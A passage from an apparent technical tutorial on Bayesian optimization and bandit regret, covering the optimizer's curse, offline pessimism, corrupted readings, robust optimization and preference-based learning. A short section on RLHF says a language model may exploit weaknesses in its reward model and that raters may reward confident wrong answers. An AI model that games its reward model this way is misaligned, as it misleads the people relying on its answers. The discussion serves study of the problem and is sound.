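After 30 days the chemist's total regret is 30. With measurements, she could have chosen 90 °C at most nine times. The proof fails at its third step, which relies on every choice adding information to conclude that the variances have a finite sum. Thompson sampling does slightly better, but its random draws still favour 90 °C with probability 0.74, so its regret grows by an average of 0.74 a day for as long as production lasts.

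She might try to restore the missing step by entering the surrogate's own predictions as results. If she enters 1.2 for 90 °C, μ stays at 1.2 and σ falls to 0.333. The variances again have a finite sum, but the confidence event fails immediately, because the true yield of 0 lies outside the new interval of 0.2 to 2.2. If she continues, the rule returns to 60 °C at most 13 times and then chooses 90 °C every time after that.

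### An inflated estimate and a poor choice

Choosing the option with the highest estimate can lead to two kinds of loss, regret and disappointment. Disappointment is the amount by which the estimate exceeds the chosen option's true value.

Smith and Winkler (2006) studied the first in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The highest of many unbiased estimates tends to be too high, as in the earlier calibration example. Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that the curse is the over-optimistic estimate, not the decision. His example is a decision tree in which chance first selects a situation and the decision-maker then picks one of two options. If both options are equally good and each estimate has an error of standard deviation 1, the higher estimate is on average 0.56 too high. Averaging over many situations removes the noise but leaves this bias.

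Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced, measured in standard deviations of the error.

| Gap between neighbouring options | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

Because of a simulation error, the original paper gave a disappointment of only 0.22 at a gap of 1. Disappointment is largest when the options are identical, in which case there is no regret. At a gap of 1, the expected regret is about 0.3.

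### What a correct prior repairs

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior and rank the options by posterior mean. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a post that quotes their paper at length, discusses why this works. The raw estimates are unbiased given the true values, but the decision-maker knows the estimates, not the true values. The posterior mean is unbiased given the estimates. Since the estimates also determine the choice, the expected true value of the chosen option x is exactly μ(x), however many options there were.

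For example, if a program scores a million candidate molecules whose true values are standard normal, and each score adds an independent standard normal error, the top score is about 6.9 on average. Half of the variance in the scores is error, so the posterior mean is half of each score. It predicts a true value of about 3.4 for the top candidate, which is right on average even without any queries.

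Without queries, the chemist loses the chance to do better. The best of the million candidates has a value of about 4.9, so her expected regret is about 1.4. That candidate has roughly a two-in-three chance of being among the thousand with the highest scores, so she would often find it if she could test those thousand accurately.

She also loses any protection against a wrong prior. Suppose the true values have a variance of only 0.25 and the errors a variance of 1.75. The scores still have a variance of 2, so they look the same as before, and the top one is again about 6.9. She still predicts a value of 3.4 for that candidate, but its true value is only about 0.9. No analysis of the million scores can distinguish the two cases, but accurate tests of the top 20 candidates easily would.

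Several commenters on the post raise this objection, asking where the prior is supposed to come from. One gives an example in which the prior determines which box is chosen. Ten boxes of gold coins are each labelled with a count. One label reads 50 and is exact. The other nine labels have noise with a standard deviation of about 8, and the highest reads 60. Each of those nine boxes actually holds 45 coins, so the box labelled 60 is the wrong choice. If the prior for the noisy boxes has mean 45 and standard deviation 5, the posterior mean for that box is about 49, and the box with exactly 50 coins is chosen. If the prior standard deviation is 10, the posterior mean is about 54, and the box labelled 60 is still chosen.

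Mudd and colleagues (2025) address the same bias on platforms that run many online experiments and use the same data to select a treatment and to estimate its effect. They shrink each experiment's estimate by a separate factor, which makes the result less sensitive to the choice of prior.

### Why offline methods subtract the uncertainty

The regret of any rule that maximizes a score s(x) splits into three parts. If x̂ is the chosen point and x\* the best one,

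f(x\*) − f(x̂) = [f(x\*) − s(x\*)] + [s(x\*) − s(x̂)] + [s(x̂) − f(x̂)].

The first part is the underestimate at the best point. The middle part is never positive, because x̂ has the highest score. The last part is the overestimate at the chosen point. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, use a similar decomposition for reinforcement learning from a fixed data set. They call the last part spurious correlation, because the choice and the error depend on the same data, and they show that it can be large even in a simple choice among options.

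When the confidence bounds hold, adding √β·σ(x) to μ(x) makes the first part of the regret at most zero, and all the regret comes from the last part. This suits a search that will test x̂ next. Subtracting it instead makes the last part at most zero, and the regret then depends on σ at the best point.

Suppose the chemist's archive contains 100 runs of a standard recipe with a true yield of 1, and one run of each of 1,000 new recipes, all with a true yield of 0. Because of noise, the highest yield recorded for a new recipe is probably about 1.62. That recipe then has μ = 1.30 and σ = 0.447, compared with μ = 1.00 and σ = 0.05 for the standard recipe.

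| Score, with √β = 3 | Standard recipe | Luckiest new recipe | Regret bound | Bound in this example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ + 3σ | 1.15 | **2.64** | 6σ(x̂) | 2.68 |
| μ | 1.00 | **1.30** | 3σ(x̂) + 3σ(x\*) | 1.49 |
| μ − 3σ | **0.85** | −0.05 | 6σ(x\*) | 0.30 |

Only the pessimistic rule chooses the standard recipe. The posterior mean fails because the prior implies that about 160 of the new recipes have a yield above 1, when none does. If the prior were correct, the posterior mean would have the highest expected yield of any rule, and choosing the standard recipe here would give up an expected 0.30. Pessimism therefore makes sense as protection against a wrong prior for someone who trusts her intervals more than her prior.

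The same caution would work poorly in a search that can still query the objective, because the search would keep running the standard recipe and never test whether a new one was better.

### Coverage

Jin and colleagues study policies that take H actions in a row, using a data set of K recorded sequences. They subtract a penalty Γ from the estimated value of every action. Γ must, with high probability, be at least as large as the estimation error everywhere. The expected regret of the resulting policy is then at most twice the sum of the penalties along the path the best policy would take. For a single choice, this reduces to the bound 2√β·σ(x\*) in the table.

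The bound is useful only if the data contain enough information about the best option, a condition called coverage. When options are unrelated, coverage means that the best option appears often enough in the data. If a tenth of the chemist's runs used the best recipe, her regret is at most 0.30 with 1,000 runs and at most 0.03 with 100,000. If none did, σ(x\*) is 1 and the bound is 6, which is too large to be informative.

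If the options are correlated, she can get a small bound without running the best recipe. The bound is 0.85 if that recipe's correlation with a thoroughly tested one is 0.99, which makes σ(x\*) 0.14, but it rises to 5.2 if the correlation is only 0.5.

For a linear model with feature vectors φ of dimension d, Jin and colleagues state the condition as

Λ ≥ I + c·K·E[φφᵀ],

where Λ is the identity matrix I plus the sum of φφᵀ over the data, c is a positive constant, and the average is over the actions of the best policy. The matrix inequality means that the data carry at least a fixed share of the information that K runs of the best policy would have given, in every direction of the feature space. Under this condition, the regret is of order d^(3/2)·H²/√K, up to logarithmic factors.

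Earlier theories often required the data to cover all actions well. Pessimism removes that requirement, so the policy can be much better than the one used to collect the data. The archive may consist mostly of mediocre recipes, as long as the best one appears often enough. By contrast, Maran and Szepesvári's bound for choosing the highest estimate from fixed data contains the largest σ among all candidates.

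Jin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the need for data that cover the best policy's path. For every algorithm, there is some problem and data set on which the expected regret is at least a constant times the uncertainty along that path. The upper bound has the same form, except that the uncertainty is also multiplied by a confidence width that grows with the feature dimension d and the horizon H.

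They also prove a version for kernels, in which the penalty is the GP-UCB bonus with its sign reversed. This version relies on the same kind of norm bound as GP-UCB's widths for fixed functions, so a wrong kernel can make the penalty too small. Without queries, the chemist has no later results that might reveal the problem.

### Optimizing designs from old data

Neural networks can search for better proteins, materials or robot designs using a fixed dataset. In the simplest method, a network learns to predict the objective, and gradient ascent then changes a design step by step to raise the prediction. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, point out that this easily produces designs for which the network's predictions are wrongly high, especially when valid designs occupy a small part of a high-dimensional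 space.

Their own method, conservative objective models (COMs), trains the network to be pessimistic where the optimizer is likely to go. It has no σ. Each training step does the following:

1. Take a design from the data and improve it by 50 steps of gradient ascent on the network's current prediction.
2. Adjust the weights to lower the prediction for the altered design and raise it for the original.
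3. In the same adjustment, fit the recorded value of the original.

After training, the program starts from the best design in the data and again takes 50 steps. Using the same number of steps keeps it in the region where training has lowered the predictions.

The theorem behind the method treats the network as a kernel model and assumes that the objective and the prediction change at a bounded rate and that the penalty is large enough. Under these assumptions, the average prediction for designs found by such steps is at most their average true value. This means the designs are no worse on average than predicted, but it doesn't bound regret, because a network that predicted a very low value for every design would also satisfy the inequality.

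Trabucco and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks from Design-Bench, a benchmark that some of them helped create. The table shows how two methods without built-in pessimism scored on the same tasks (higher is better). The task names indicate which tasks use a fitted model to compute the "true" score.

| Task | True score from | Best design in the data | Gradient ascent | Bayesian optimization |
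|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein fluorescence | fitted model | 0.789 | 0.864 | 0.254 |
| DNA binding | exact evaluation | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.798 |
| Ribosome loading | fitted model | 0.593 | 0.695 | 0.684 |
| Superconductor | fitted model | 0.399 | 0.518 | 0.402 |
| Ant robot | exact evaluation | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.819 |
| D'Kitty robot | exact evaluation | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.896 |
| Hopper controller | exact evaluation | 1.000 | 1.035 | 0.550 |

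On the ant robot task, gradient ascent produced a design about half as good as one already in the data. Bayesian optimization, here using a version of expected improvement that could not query the true objective, did much worse than the data on two tasks. Trabucco and colleagues report that only COMs beat the best recorded design on all seven tasks. COMs had an average normalized score of 0.985, compared with 0.852 for the runner-up, gradient ascent on the mean prediction of several networks.

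Ignoring uncertainty was often harmless, though. Plain gradient ascent improved on the data in five tasks, and on DNA binding it scored higher than COMs, which reached 0.945. So the failure depends on the task, and a user with only a fixed archive can't tell in advance whether it will happen.

The reported scores for every method are also higher than someone who has to commit to a single design should expect. Each method proposed 128 designs, and its score is the true value of the best one. If the true values were independent and normally distributed, the best would be about 2.6 standard deviations above their average. A laboratory would need 128 experiments to find it, so these scores describe a search with one large batch of queries at the end.

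Tuning is also difficult without queries. COMs uses one setting for the strength of its pessimism on all continuous tasks and another on all discrete ones. Trabucco and colleagues evaluated the true objective to show that these settings work, but a user who cannot query the objective cannot run the same check on a new problem.

In the three tasks with fitted scores, the objective treated as true is itself a surrogate. A protein that scores well has high predicted fluorescence, but no experiment has confirmed that it glows. A method could even score better by finding designs that the scoring model overestimates.

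### Regret relative to the answers received

Maran and Szepesvári define the objective f(x) as the expected value of the answer y when the learner queries x, which is equivalent to the usual assumption of zero-mean noise. Even for a search that keeps querying, a low-regret guarantee is therefore relative to whatever the answers measure on average.

Suppose the chemist's instrument counts a by-product as product. At 60 °C the true yield is 1 and the average reading is 1. At 90 °C the true yield is 0, but the by-product raises the average reading to 1.2. GP-UCB will correctly learn that 90 °C has the higher reading and settle there. Its regret measured in readings then grows more slowly than T, but its regret in actual yield grows by 1 a day. More runs would correct an overestimate from one lucky run, but here they only narrow the surrogate's uncertainty around the wrong yield. Held-out results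 and calibration checks won't reveal the error either, because they rely on the same instrument.

If the average answer is off by at most b at every point, the error adds at most 2b per round to the regret in true quality, as with misspecification. For this instrument b is at least 1.2, so the bound allows an extra loss of 2.4 a day. Jin and colleagues need the equivalent assumption for fixed data, that each recorded reward comes from the process the policy is supposed to do well in.

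When the queries return an evaluator's approval, the theorem guarantees high approval, which implies high quality only to the extent that the evaluator approves of high-quality solutions.

Both problems occur in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training language models. Raters compare pairs of responses, a reward model is trained to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to score well on the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of the method, describes the reward model as a surrogate objective and warns that the language model may exploit its weaknesses. If nobody collects new comparisons while the language model is being trained, the reward model's data stay fixed, as in the chemist's plant.

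New comparisons can correct the reward model's errors about what raters prefer, but not the raters' own errors. The standard statistical model defines a response's reward only through the probability that raters choose it over others. If raters tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the wrong answer has the higher reward, and a perfect reward model would reproduce that preference.

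## When answers are corrupted or inputs are perturbed

The chemist can average out random noise by repeating a run, but repetition may not fix distortions caused by tampering or a faulty sensor. Someone may alter the yields she records, or the reaction may run at a different temperature from the one she chose, and these two problems need different defences.

### How one bad reading can ruin a search

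Suppose two unrelated temperatures have true yields of 1 and 0.5. As before, the prior variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.25 and √β = 3, and the random noise happens to be zero. On the first run at the better temperature, someone subtracts 2.1 from the reading, which becomes −1.1. That temperature then has a posterior mean of −0.88, a σ of 0.447 and a score of 0.46. The other temperature's score never falls below its true yield of 0.5, so GP-UCB never returns to the better one, and the chemist loses 0.5 a day from then on.

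Bogunovic, Krause and Scarlett (2020), in *Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, consider an adversary who knows f and adds c_t to the observation in round t, where the sizes |c_t| sum to at most C over the whole search. In their illustration, a total corruption of 3.5 is enough to make GP-UCB abandon the region around the global maximum.

Han and Scarlett (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Gaussian Process Bandits*, explain why attacks can succeed with so little total alteration. The attacker picks a target region and lowers readings only outside it, so that the altered function peaks inside. If the altered function still satisfies the norm bound, GP-UCB's guarantee applies to it, and the search soon makes few queries outside the target. The attacker leaves readings inside the target unchanged, so the total alteration needed is at most the largest single alteration times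 the number of clearly suboptimal queries that an undisturbed search could make.

For smooth Matérn kernels this number grows slowly, for example like √T. Ignoring constants, about 1,000 altered readings could then steer almost all of a million queries into the target region. The attacker needs a smaller budget when the search rule has a better guarantee. The attacker doesn't have to know f, because subtracting a large enough amount everywhere outside the target can also work.

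### Widening the intervals

The defence of Bogunovic and colleagues adapts the argument used for misspecification. The squared corruptions add up to at most C², so the adversary can shift μ(x) by at most

(C/√λ) · σ(x).

Their first algorithm adds C/√λ to the usual width √β_t and otherwise works like GP-UCB. In the example, this raises the width from 3 to 7.2. After the bad reading, the better temperature has a score of 2.34, so the chemist returns to it. But a temperature 0.5 below the best can now receive 208 queries instead of 36. A larger λ also makes the surrogate follow single readings less closely, but if λ is too large, they barely change it.

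The wider intervals add a term of order C√(γ_T·T) to the regret bound, so each unit of corruption adds more to the bound as the search gets longer. With a million rounds and γ_T = 100, each unit adds 10,000, ignoring constants, and the bound becomes useless once C reaches a few hundred.

This algorithm requires C as an input, and it explores too much when the readings are uncorrupted. Fast-Slow GP-UCB, from the same paper, addresses both problems by running several copies of the search. When C is known, a slow copy makes each query with probability 1/C, and a fast copy makes the rest. The adversary must choose the corruption before the random choice of copy, so the slow copy receives about one unit of corruption on average and needs only slightly wider intervals. The fast copy uses ordinary intervals but cannot query points that the slow copy has ruled out. If their intervals contradict each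 other, the readings must be corrupt, and the method switches to the first algorithm.

When C is unknown, the algorithm runs about log₂ T copies and picks the ℓ-th with probability 2^(−ℓ). Every copy with 2^ℓ ≥ C is then robust. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret has the usual order when there is no corruption, and the bound is about C times as large when there is.

### Repeating runs so that corruption costs more

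Bogunovic, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Robust Phased Elimination Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandits*, obtain a bound in which C adds to the ordinary regret instead of multiplying it. Their algorithm, RGP-PE, takes C as an input. Like the phased algorithm for misspecification, it starts afresh in each of a series of ever longer epochs, which have four steps:

1. Build a list of points by repeatedly selecting the surviving point with the largest σ, but update σ only when det(I + K/λ) has grown by a fixed factor, such as 2.
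2. Run each listed point in proportion to how often the first step selected it, and at least a minimum number of times.
3. Average the readings at each point and compute μ from the averages.
4. Drop points by the same rule as the phased algorithm, using intervals widened for corruption.

Updating σ rarely keeps the list short. The logarithm of the determinant is twice the information gain, so it is at most 2γ_T, and the determinant can double at most 2γ_T/ln 2 times. With γ_T = 100, the list has at most about 290 points, and each receives at least about 1/290 of the epoch's runs. The adversary then has to corrupt averages instead of single readings. Shifting the average of 1,000 runs by 0.1 uses 100 units of the budget.

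In an epoch of u runs, the extra width is of order Cγ_T/√u, and σ at the surviving points is of order √(γ_T/u). Their product is the extra loss per round, Cγ_T^(3/2)/u. Over u rounds this adds up to Cγ_T^(3/2), however long the epoch is, and there are at most log₂ T epochs. For a finite set of points, the regret is therefore of order

√(γ_T·T) + C·γ_T^(3/2),

up to logarithmic factors. The first term is also better than GP-UCB's γ_T·√T, because the choice of points in an epoch doesn't depend on that epoch's readings, so the ordinary part of the width doesn't need to grow with γ_T.

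The corruption term is smaller than the earlier one when γ_T is below √T. With a million rounds and γ_T = 100, each unit of corruption adds 1,000 to the bound instead of 10,000. In a short search, the constants make the new term larger than the earlier one. With a list of 290 points and λ = 1, the extra width is smaller than the first algorithm's C only in epochs longer than about 84,000 runs.

### What no algorithm can avoid

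Some regret proportional to C is unavoidable. Bogunovic and colleagues consider two functions with values between −1 and 1 whose good regions do not overlap. If an adversary sets every reading to zero for the first C rounds, the chemist cannot tell during those rounds which function is the true one. Whatever she does, she has regret of order C on at least one of them.

*On Lower Bounds for Standard and Robust Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Cai and Scarlett, 2020) proves a stronger bound for deterministic algorithms, which holds even without random noise. The function again has a bump of height about ε in one of M places, and the adversary erases it from every reading. This uses about ε of the adversary's budget C per query near the bump and almost none elsewhere, so the learner needs about C/ε queries there to exhaust the budget. Because the bump could be in any of the M places, the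 learner has to make that many queries in most of them, each adding about ε to the regret, for a total of order M·C.

For the Matérn kernel, this gives a lower bound of order C^(ν/(ν+d))·T^(d/(ν+d)). The table compares this bound with the corruption terms of the two upper bounds for ν = 5/2, C = 100 and a million rounds, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

| Number of settings d | GP-UCB with wider intervals | RGP-PE | Lower bound |
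|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 316,000 | 3,160 | 1,390 |
| 2 | 720,000 | 37,300 | 6,000 |
| 5 | 3,160,000 | 3,160,000 | 46,400 |

If yields lie between −1 and 1, the regret cannot exceed two million. With five settings, both upper bounds are larger than that, so they guarantee nothing. For the squared exponential kernel, the gap between the upper and lower bounds is only logarithmic in T, with C·ln^(3d/2) T for RGP-PE and C·ln^(d/2) T for the lower bound.

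The upper and lower bounds are closer in the linear case, where RGP-PE's corruption term is of order C·d^(3/2), compared with a lower bound of C·d. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) obtains regret of order d√T + dC even when an adversary also chooses a new reward function in every round. That algorithm, too, needs a known corruption budget.

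### Experiments with corrupted readings

Bogunovic and colleagues (2022) ran 50,000 rounds on a synthetic function and a robot-pushing task, each with 100 candidate points. They tried five attacks with total budgets of 50 and 100, which average only 0.001 and 0.002 per round. In the results they highlight, GP-UCB's regret grew linearly under four of the attacks on the synthetic function and under two on the robot task.

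Both robust algorithms withstood all five. GP-UCB with wider intervals, the older of the two, generally had lower regret than RGP-PE despite its weaker guarantee. Bogunovic and colleagues suggest that the analysis of GP-UCB may be loose or that RGP-PE's constants may be large. They also found the interval widths from the theory too conservative and used a much smaller allowance for corruption in both algorithms, so the experiments do not test the guarantees as stated.

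### A small error in every reading

A corruption budget C is a useful limit only if it grows more slowly than T. If every reading may be off by 0.01, then C = 0.01T, and the lower bound of order C is linear in T. For example, if the best temperature beats the next best by 0.01, an adversary can make their readings identical in every round. This is the fixed-bias case of misspecification with ε = 0.01.

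The misspecification bound is also tighter in this case because it uses the fact that no single error is large. Over 10,000 rounds, the squares of errors of 0.01 add up to 1, so the errors shift μ by at most σ/√λ. The same errors give a corruption budget of C = 100. The budget argument has to allow for an adversary who puts all of it into one reading, which could shift μ by up to 100σ/√λ.

Budgets also handle rare but extreme errors poorly, because one sensor failure that records a yield of 10,000 uses up almost any plausible C. *Robust Bayesian Optimisation with Unbounded Corruptions* (Ezzerg, Bogunovic and Knoblauch, 2025) therefore limits the number of corrupted readings instead of their size. It combines the upper-confidence rule with a robust form of GP regression, and proves sublinear regret with up to order T^(1/4) corruptions for one version and T^(1/7) for another. Ignoring constants,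 that is about 32 and 7 corrupted readings in a million. When there are no outliers, the bounds match those of standard GP-UCB.

*Robust Bayesian Optimization with Q-Exponential Surrogates* (Suwandi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process surrogate with one that has heavier tails and wider intervals. A parameter q controls the tails, and setting q = 2 recovers the Gaussian process. In signal-processing tasks with sudden outliers, the method improved on the strongest alternative by about 0.7 decibels in one task and 1.1 to 1.2 decibels in another. On clean data, it did at least as well as existing methods.

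Another approach replaces the fixed objective with a new function that an adversary chooses in every round. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Adversarial Kernelized Bandits* (2026) shows that a kernel version of Exp3, a randomized algorithm that favours options with high estimated rewards, has nearly optimal regret. This regret is measured against the best single point under the adversary's functions, so low regret doesn't ensure a good yield under an original, uncorrupted f.

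### Biases that cancel in pairs

Some biases do no lasting harm even if they affect every reading. If an instrument reads 0.5 too high whatever the temperature, the best temperature still has the highest average reading. Kirschner and Krause (2021), in *Bias-Robust Bayesian Optimization via Dueling Bandits*, study readings of the form

y_t = f(x_t) + b_t + noise,

where the bias b_t may change from round to round and depend on earlier results, but not on the current point. They convert these readings into comparisons between two points. This is the dueling bandit problem, which also describes learning from preferences.

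One method is to run both points in random order and subtract the readings. Any bias common to both cancels. If the two biases differ by at most D, the remaining bias acts like extra noise with variance at most D². For this to work, both biases must be set before the chemist chooses the pair.

The other method needs only one run. The chemist picks one of the two points at random and doubles the reading, adding a minus sign if she picked the second. With true yields of 1.0 and 0.6 and a bias of 0.5, she records either 3.0 or −2.2. These average to 0.4, the true difference. The estimate is noisier, though, because its variance now grows with the square of the bias.

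Kirschner and Krause choose each pair by weighing its estimated regret against the information it would provide. They obtain sublinear regret even if a bias of constant size affects every round, which would make C proportional to T. Their method suits detectors that readjust their own range, or several people tuning separate settings of one machine at the same time, if the effects of those settings are additive.

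Taking paired differences doesn't help when the bias depends on the chosen point. In the earlier example, the by-product left the average reading at 60 °C at 1 but raised the average at 90 °C from 0 to 1.2. The paired difference therefore averages −0.2 instead of the true +1, and taking more pairs makes the chemist more confident in the wrong answer. An adversary who sees the chosen temperature before altering the reading can cause the same kind of error.

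### When the chosen input shifts

Now suppose the readings are uncorrupted, but the production plant can hold a temperature only to within 5 °C. The yield is 1 at 60 °C but drops to 0.2 at 55 °C. At 80 °C it is 0.8, and it stays above 0.7 from 75 to 85 °C. An ordinary search would recommend 60 °C because the yield is highest there, but 80 °C is the better choice for the plant.

Bogunovic, Scarlett and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, look for the point with the best worst case,

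max over x of min over ‖h‖ ≤ ξ of f(x + h),

where ξ is the largest possible shift. The robust regret of a recommendation is the gap between its worst case and the best possible worst case, which is at least 0.5 for 60 °C. Their algorithm, StableOpt, assumes that the chemist controls the temperature exactly during the search. In each round it does the following:

1. Choose the point x̃ whose lowest upper bound within distance ξ is highest.
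2. Find the shift h that leads from x̃ to the lowest lower bound within that distance.
3. Query x̃ + h, not x̃ itself, and update the surrogate.

The algorithm chooses x̃ using the upper confidence bound and the shift h using the lower one. On the confidence event, the first choice ensures that the best achievable worst-case value is at most the upper bound at x̃ + h, and the second ensures that the worst-case value of x̃ is at least the lower bound at x̃ + h. The robust regret of x̃ is therefore at most the distance between the two bounds, 2√β_t·σ(x̃ + h). This is the same one-round bound as for GP-UCB, and querying x̃ + h reduces σ at the point that appears in the bound.

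At the end, StableOpt recommends the x̃ whose worst-case lower bound was highest when it was chosen. Its robust regret is at most

√(8·β_T·γ_T / (T·ln(1 + 1/λ))),

which equals GP-UCB's cumulative bound divided by T. Protection against shifts thus costs nothing in the guarantee, although the maximization in the first step is harder to compute. For Matérn kernels the guarantee requires d < 2ν, so at ν = 5/2 it covers at most four settings. Cai and Scarlett show that any algorithm needs at least as many queries, up to constants, as their lower bound for the ordinary problem requires, even if it only has to succeed with a probability of two thirds. Their hard functions contain narrow valleys that an adversary can push the recommended point into, and the learner can detect a valley only by sampling inside it.

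Bogunovic and colleagues (2018) tested StableOpt with a constant width of 2. One objective was a two-variable polynomial with a maximum of 20.82, but shifting the input from that maximum by at most 0.5 could lower the value to −22.34. The point with the best worst-case value, −4.33, was in a different region. StableOpt clearly beat the alternatives over 100 rounds, averaged over 100 repetitions. In later rounds, the alternatives recommended points near the ordinary maximum.

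The same max–min form covers uncertainty about things other than the input. In a robot-pushing task, the goal was to find a push that worked for either of two target locations, and StableOpt did best except in some very early rounds. In a film recommendation task, the goal was to find which of 80 groups of films had the highest minimum rating for a given user. StableOpt was the only one of three methods to find that group.

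*Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) considers shifts that also occur during the search. The user specifies an acceptable yield instead of the size of the shift. One of the paper's two algorithms then picks the point that, by an optimistic estimate, tolerates the largest shift before the yield falls below that level.

All these guarantees need a correct kernel and a limit on the adversary, whether on total corruption, the number of bad readings, the bias in a round or the size of a shift. StableOpt's pessimism, for example, works only if its lower bounds are valid. If the length-scale is too long, the model can miss a narrow valley between two tested temperatures, just as it can miss a peak. StableOpt is then unlikely to test the valley, and the plant's furnace may drift into it.

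## Learning from comparisons instead of scores

In every search so far, each query returned a number, but some qualities can't be measured with an instrument. If the chemist wants the temperature that gives a syrup the best taste, she has to ask a taster, who may score the same syrup 7 out of 10 today and 6 tomorrow. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, note that people judge absolute magnitudes badly but find it much easier to say which of two options they prefer. Their examples include thermal comfort, visual design and robot gait. In preferential Bayesian optimization, each query therefore consists of two points, and the answer is only which one the person prefers.

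### The Bradley–Terry model

The surrogate needs a rule that links these answers to the objective f, which in this setting goes by the name of utility. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(x beats x′) = s(f(x) − f(x′)), with s(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

Under this logistic function s, two options with equal utility each win half the time. An option whose utility is higher by 1 wins 73% of comparisons, and one whose utility is higher by 2 wins 88%. The model follows, for example, if the taster's impression of each syrup is its utility plus independent noise from a Gumbel distribution, and she picks the syrup that impressed her more.

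Adding 100 to every utility changes none of these probabilities, so the chemist can learn only differences in utility from comparisons. The maximum stays in the same place, so she can still find the best temperature, but she may not learn whether the syrup tastes good. She can learn the scale of f, because doubling every utility would make the taster's answers more predictable.

Since each round uses two points, the usual regret averages their shortfalls:

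r_t = f(x\*) − [f(x_t) + f(x_t′)]/2.

If the two syrups are 1 and 2 below the best, the regret is 1.5. Another version averages the probabilities that x\* would beat each of them, here 0.73 and 0.88, and subtracts 1/2, which gives 0.31. The two versions agree up to constants that depend on the range of f. In both, a round has zero regret only if both points are optimal. A search with a single best temperature must therefore end by comparing it with itself, which provides no information.

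### A kernel on pairs

Write h(x, x′) for the difference f(x) − f(x′). If f is a draw from a GP with kernel k, the covariance between two such differences is

k_D((x₁, x₁′), (x₂, x₂′)) = k(x₁, x₂) + k(x₁′, x₂′) − k(x₁, x₂′) − k(x₁′, x₂).

This is the dueling kernel from *Bandits with Preference Feedback* by Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause. When k(x, x) = 1 for every x, the difference between the function's values at x and x′ has prior variance 2 − 2k(x, x′). This variance is 2 for two temperatures whose values are uncorrelated, 0.02 for two whose values have correlation 0.99, and 0 for a temperature paired with itself.

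The norm of h under the dueling kernel is never larger than the norm of f under k, so B bounds both. Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* that the eigenvalues of the dueling kernel are twice those of k, so γ_T grows at the same rate as it does for k, even though a pair has 2d coordinates instead of d.

The formula for the posterior mean no longer applies, because the answers are wins and losses. The program instead looks for the h that minimizes

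−Σ ln(probability of the observed answer under h) + (λ/2)‖h‖².

This is a convex problem with one unknown weight per comparison. Developers of language models minimize a similar loss when they train a reward model on human comparisons.

### The regret proof with comparisons

Xu and colleagues replace the confidence intervals with a set of plausible functions, which contains every function of norm at most B whose log-likelihood is within some margin of the maximum. Suppose the taster compares the same two syrups ten times and prefers the first one eight times. The best-fitting difference is ln 4, or 1.39. With a margin of 2, the plausible differences run from −0.02 to 3.33. The range extends further above 1.39 than below it because large differences all predict nearly the same answers.

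Their algorithm, POP-BO, has three steps in each round:

1. Take the previous round's new point x_{t−1} as the reference.
2. Find the point x_t and the plausible function f̃ that make f̃(x_t) − f̃(x_{t−1}) as large as possible.
3. Ask for a comparison of x_t with x_{t−1}, and update the set.

The four steps of the GP-UCB proof carry over. With high probability, the set contains f in every round. Since x_t and f̃ have the largest plausible advantage over the reference,

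f(x\*) − f(x_t) ≤ [f̃(x_t) − f̃(x_{t−1})] − [f(x_t) − f(x_{t−1})].

The right-hand side is the error of f̃ on the pair the taster is about to compare. This error is at most a constant times √β_t·σ(x_t, x_{t−1}), and comparing that pair reduces σ there. The last two steps are the same as before and give regret of order √(β_T·γ_T·T). Xu and colleagues use the sum k(x₁, x₂) + k(x₁′, x₂′) as their kernel on pairs, which doesn't change the argument.

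The weak point is the margin. The one they prove valid makes β_T grow like √(γ_T·T), so the regret bound is of order (γ_T·T)^(3/4).

At the end, the chemist has no scores for picking the best result, so POP-BO recommends the x_t from the round in which the bound on its regret was smallest.

### Choosing both points together

Pásztor and colleagues choose the pair as a game between a leader and a follower. Let L(x, x′) and U(x, x′) be the lower and upper confidence bounds on the probability that x beats x′. Each round of their algorithm, MaxMinLCB, does the following:

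1. Keep every x that could still be the best, meaning that U(x, x′) ≥ 1/2 for every x′.
2. For each remaining x, find its strongest opponent, the remaining x′ with the lowest L(x, x′).
3. Choose the x whose lowest L is highest, and compare it with that opponent.

The leader is a safe choice, because even its worst case is good. The follower is an optimistic one, because it might win by a lot. The leader's regret, measured as a probability, satisfies

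P(x\* beats x_t) − 1/2 ≤ 1/2 − L(x_t, x\*) ≤ 1/2 − L(x_t, x_t′) ≤ U(x_t, x_t′) − L(x_t, x_t′).

The second inequality holds because the follower has the lowest L, and the third holds because the leader passed the test in step 1. The published proof instead compares the widths of two intervals, and an inequality is reversed in one of its two cases.

The width is

√β_t = B + √(κ(γ_t + ln(1/δ))/(2λ)),

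where κ measures how flat the logistic curve becomes. Apart from the factor κ/λ, this is almost Chowdhury and Gopalan's width for scored feedback with R = 0.5. The regret bound is of order γ_T·√T, the same as theirs for GP-UCB, but with an extra factor of κ².

Kayal and colleagues remove the remaining √γ_T by choosing pairs without looking at the answers. Their algorithm, MR-LPF, divides the T comparisons into a few rounds. For T = 10,000, the rounds have 100, 1,000, 3,163, 5,625 and 112 comparisons. Each round has three steps:

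1. Compare the two surviving points with the largest σ(x, x′), update σ, and repeat until the round ends.
2. Fit h to the answers from this round only.
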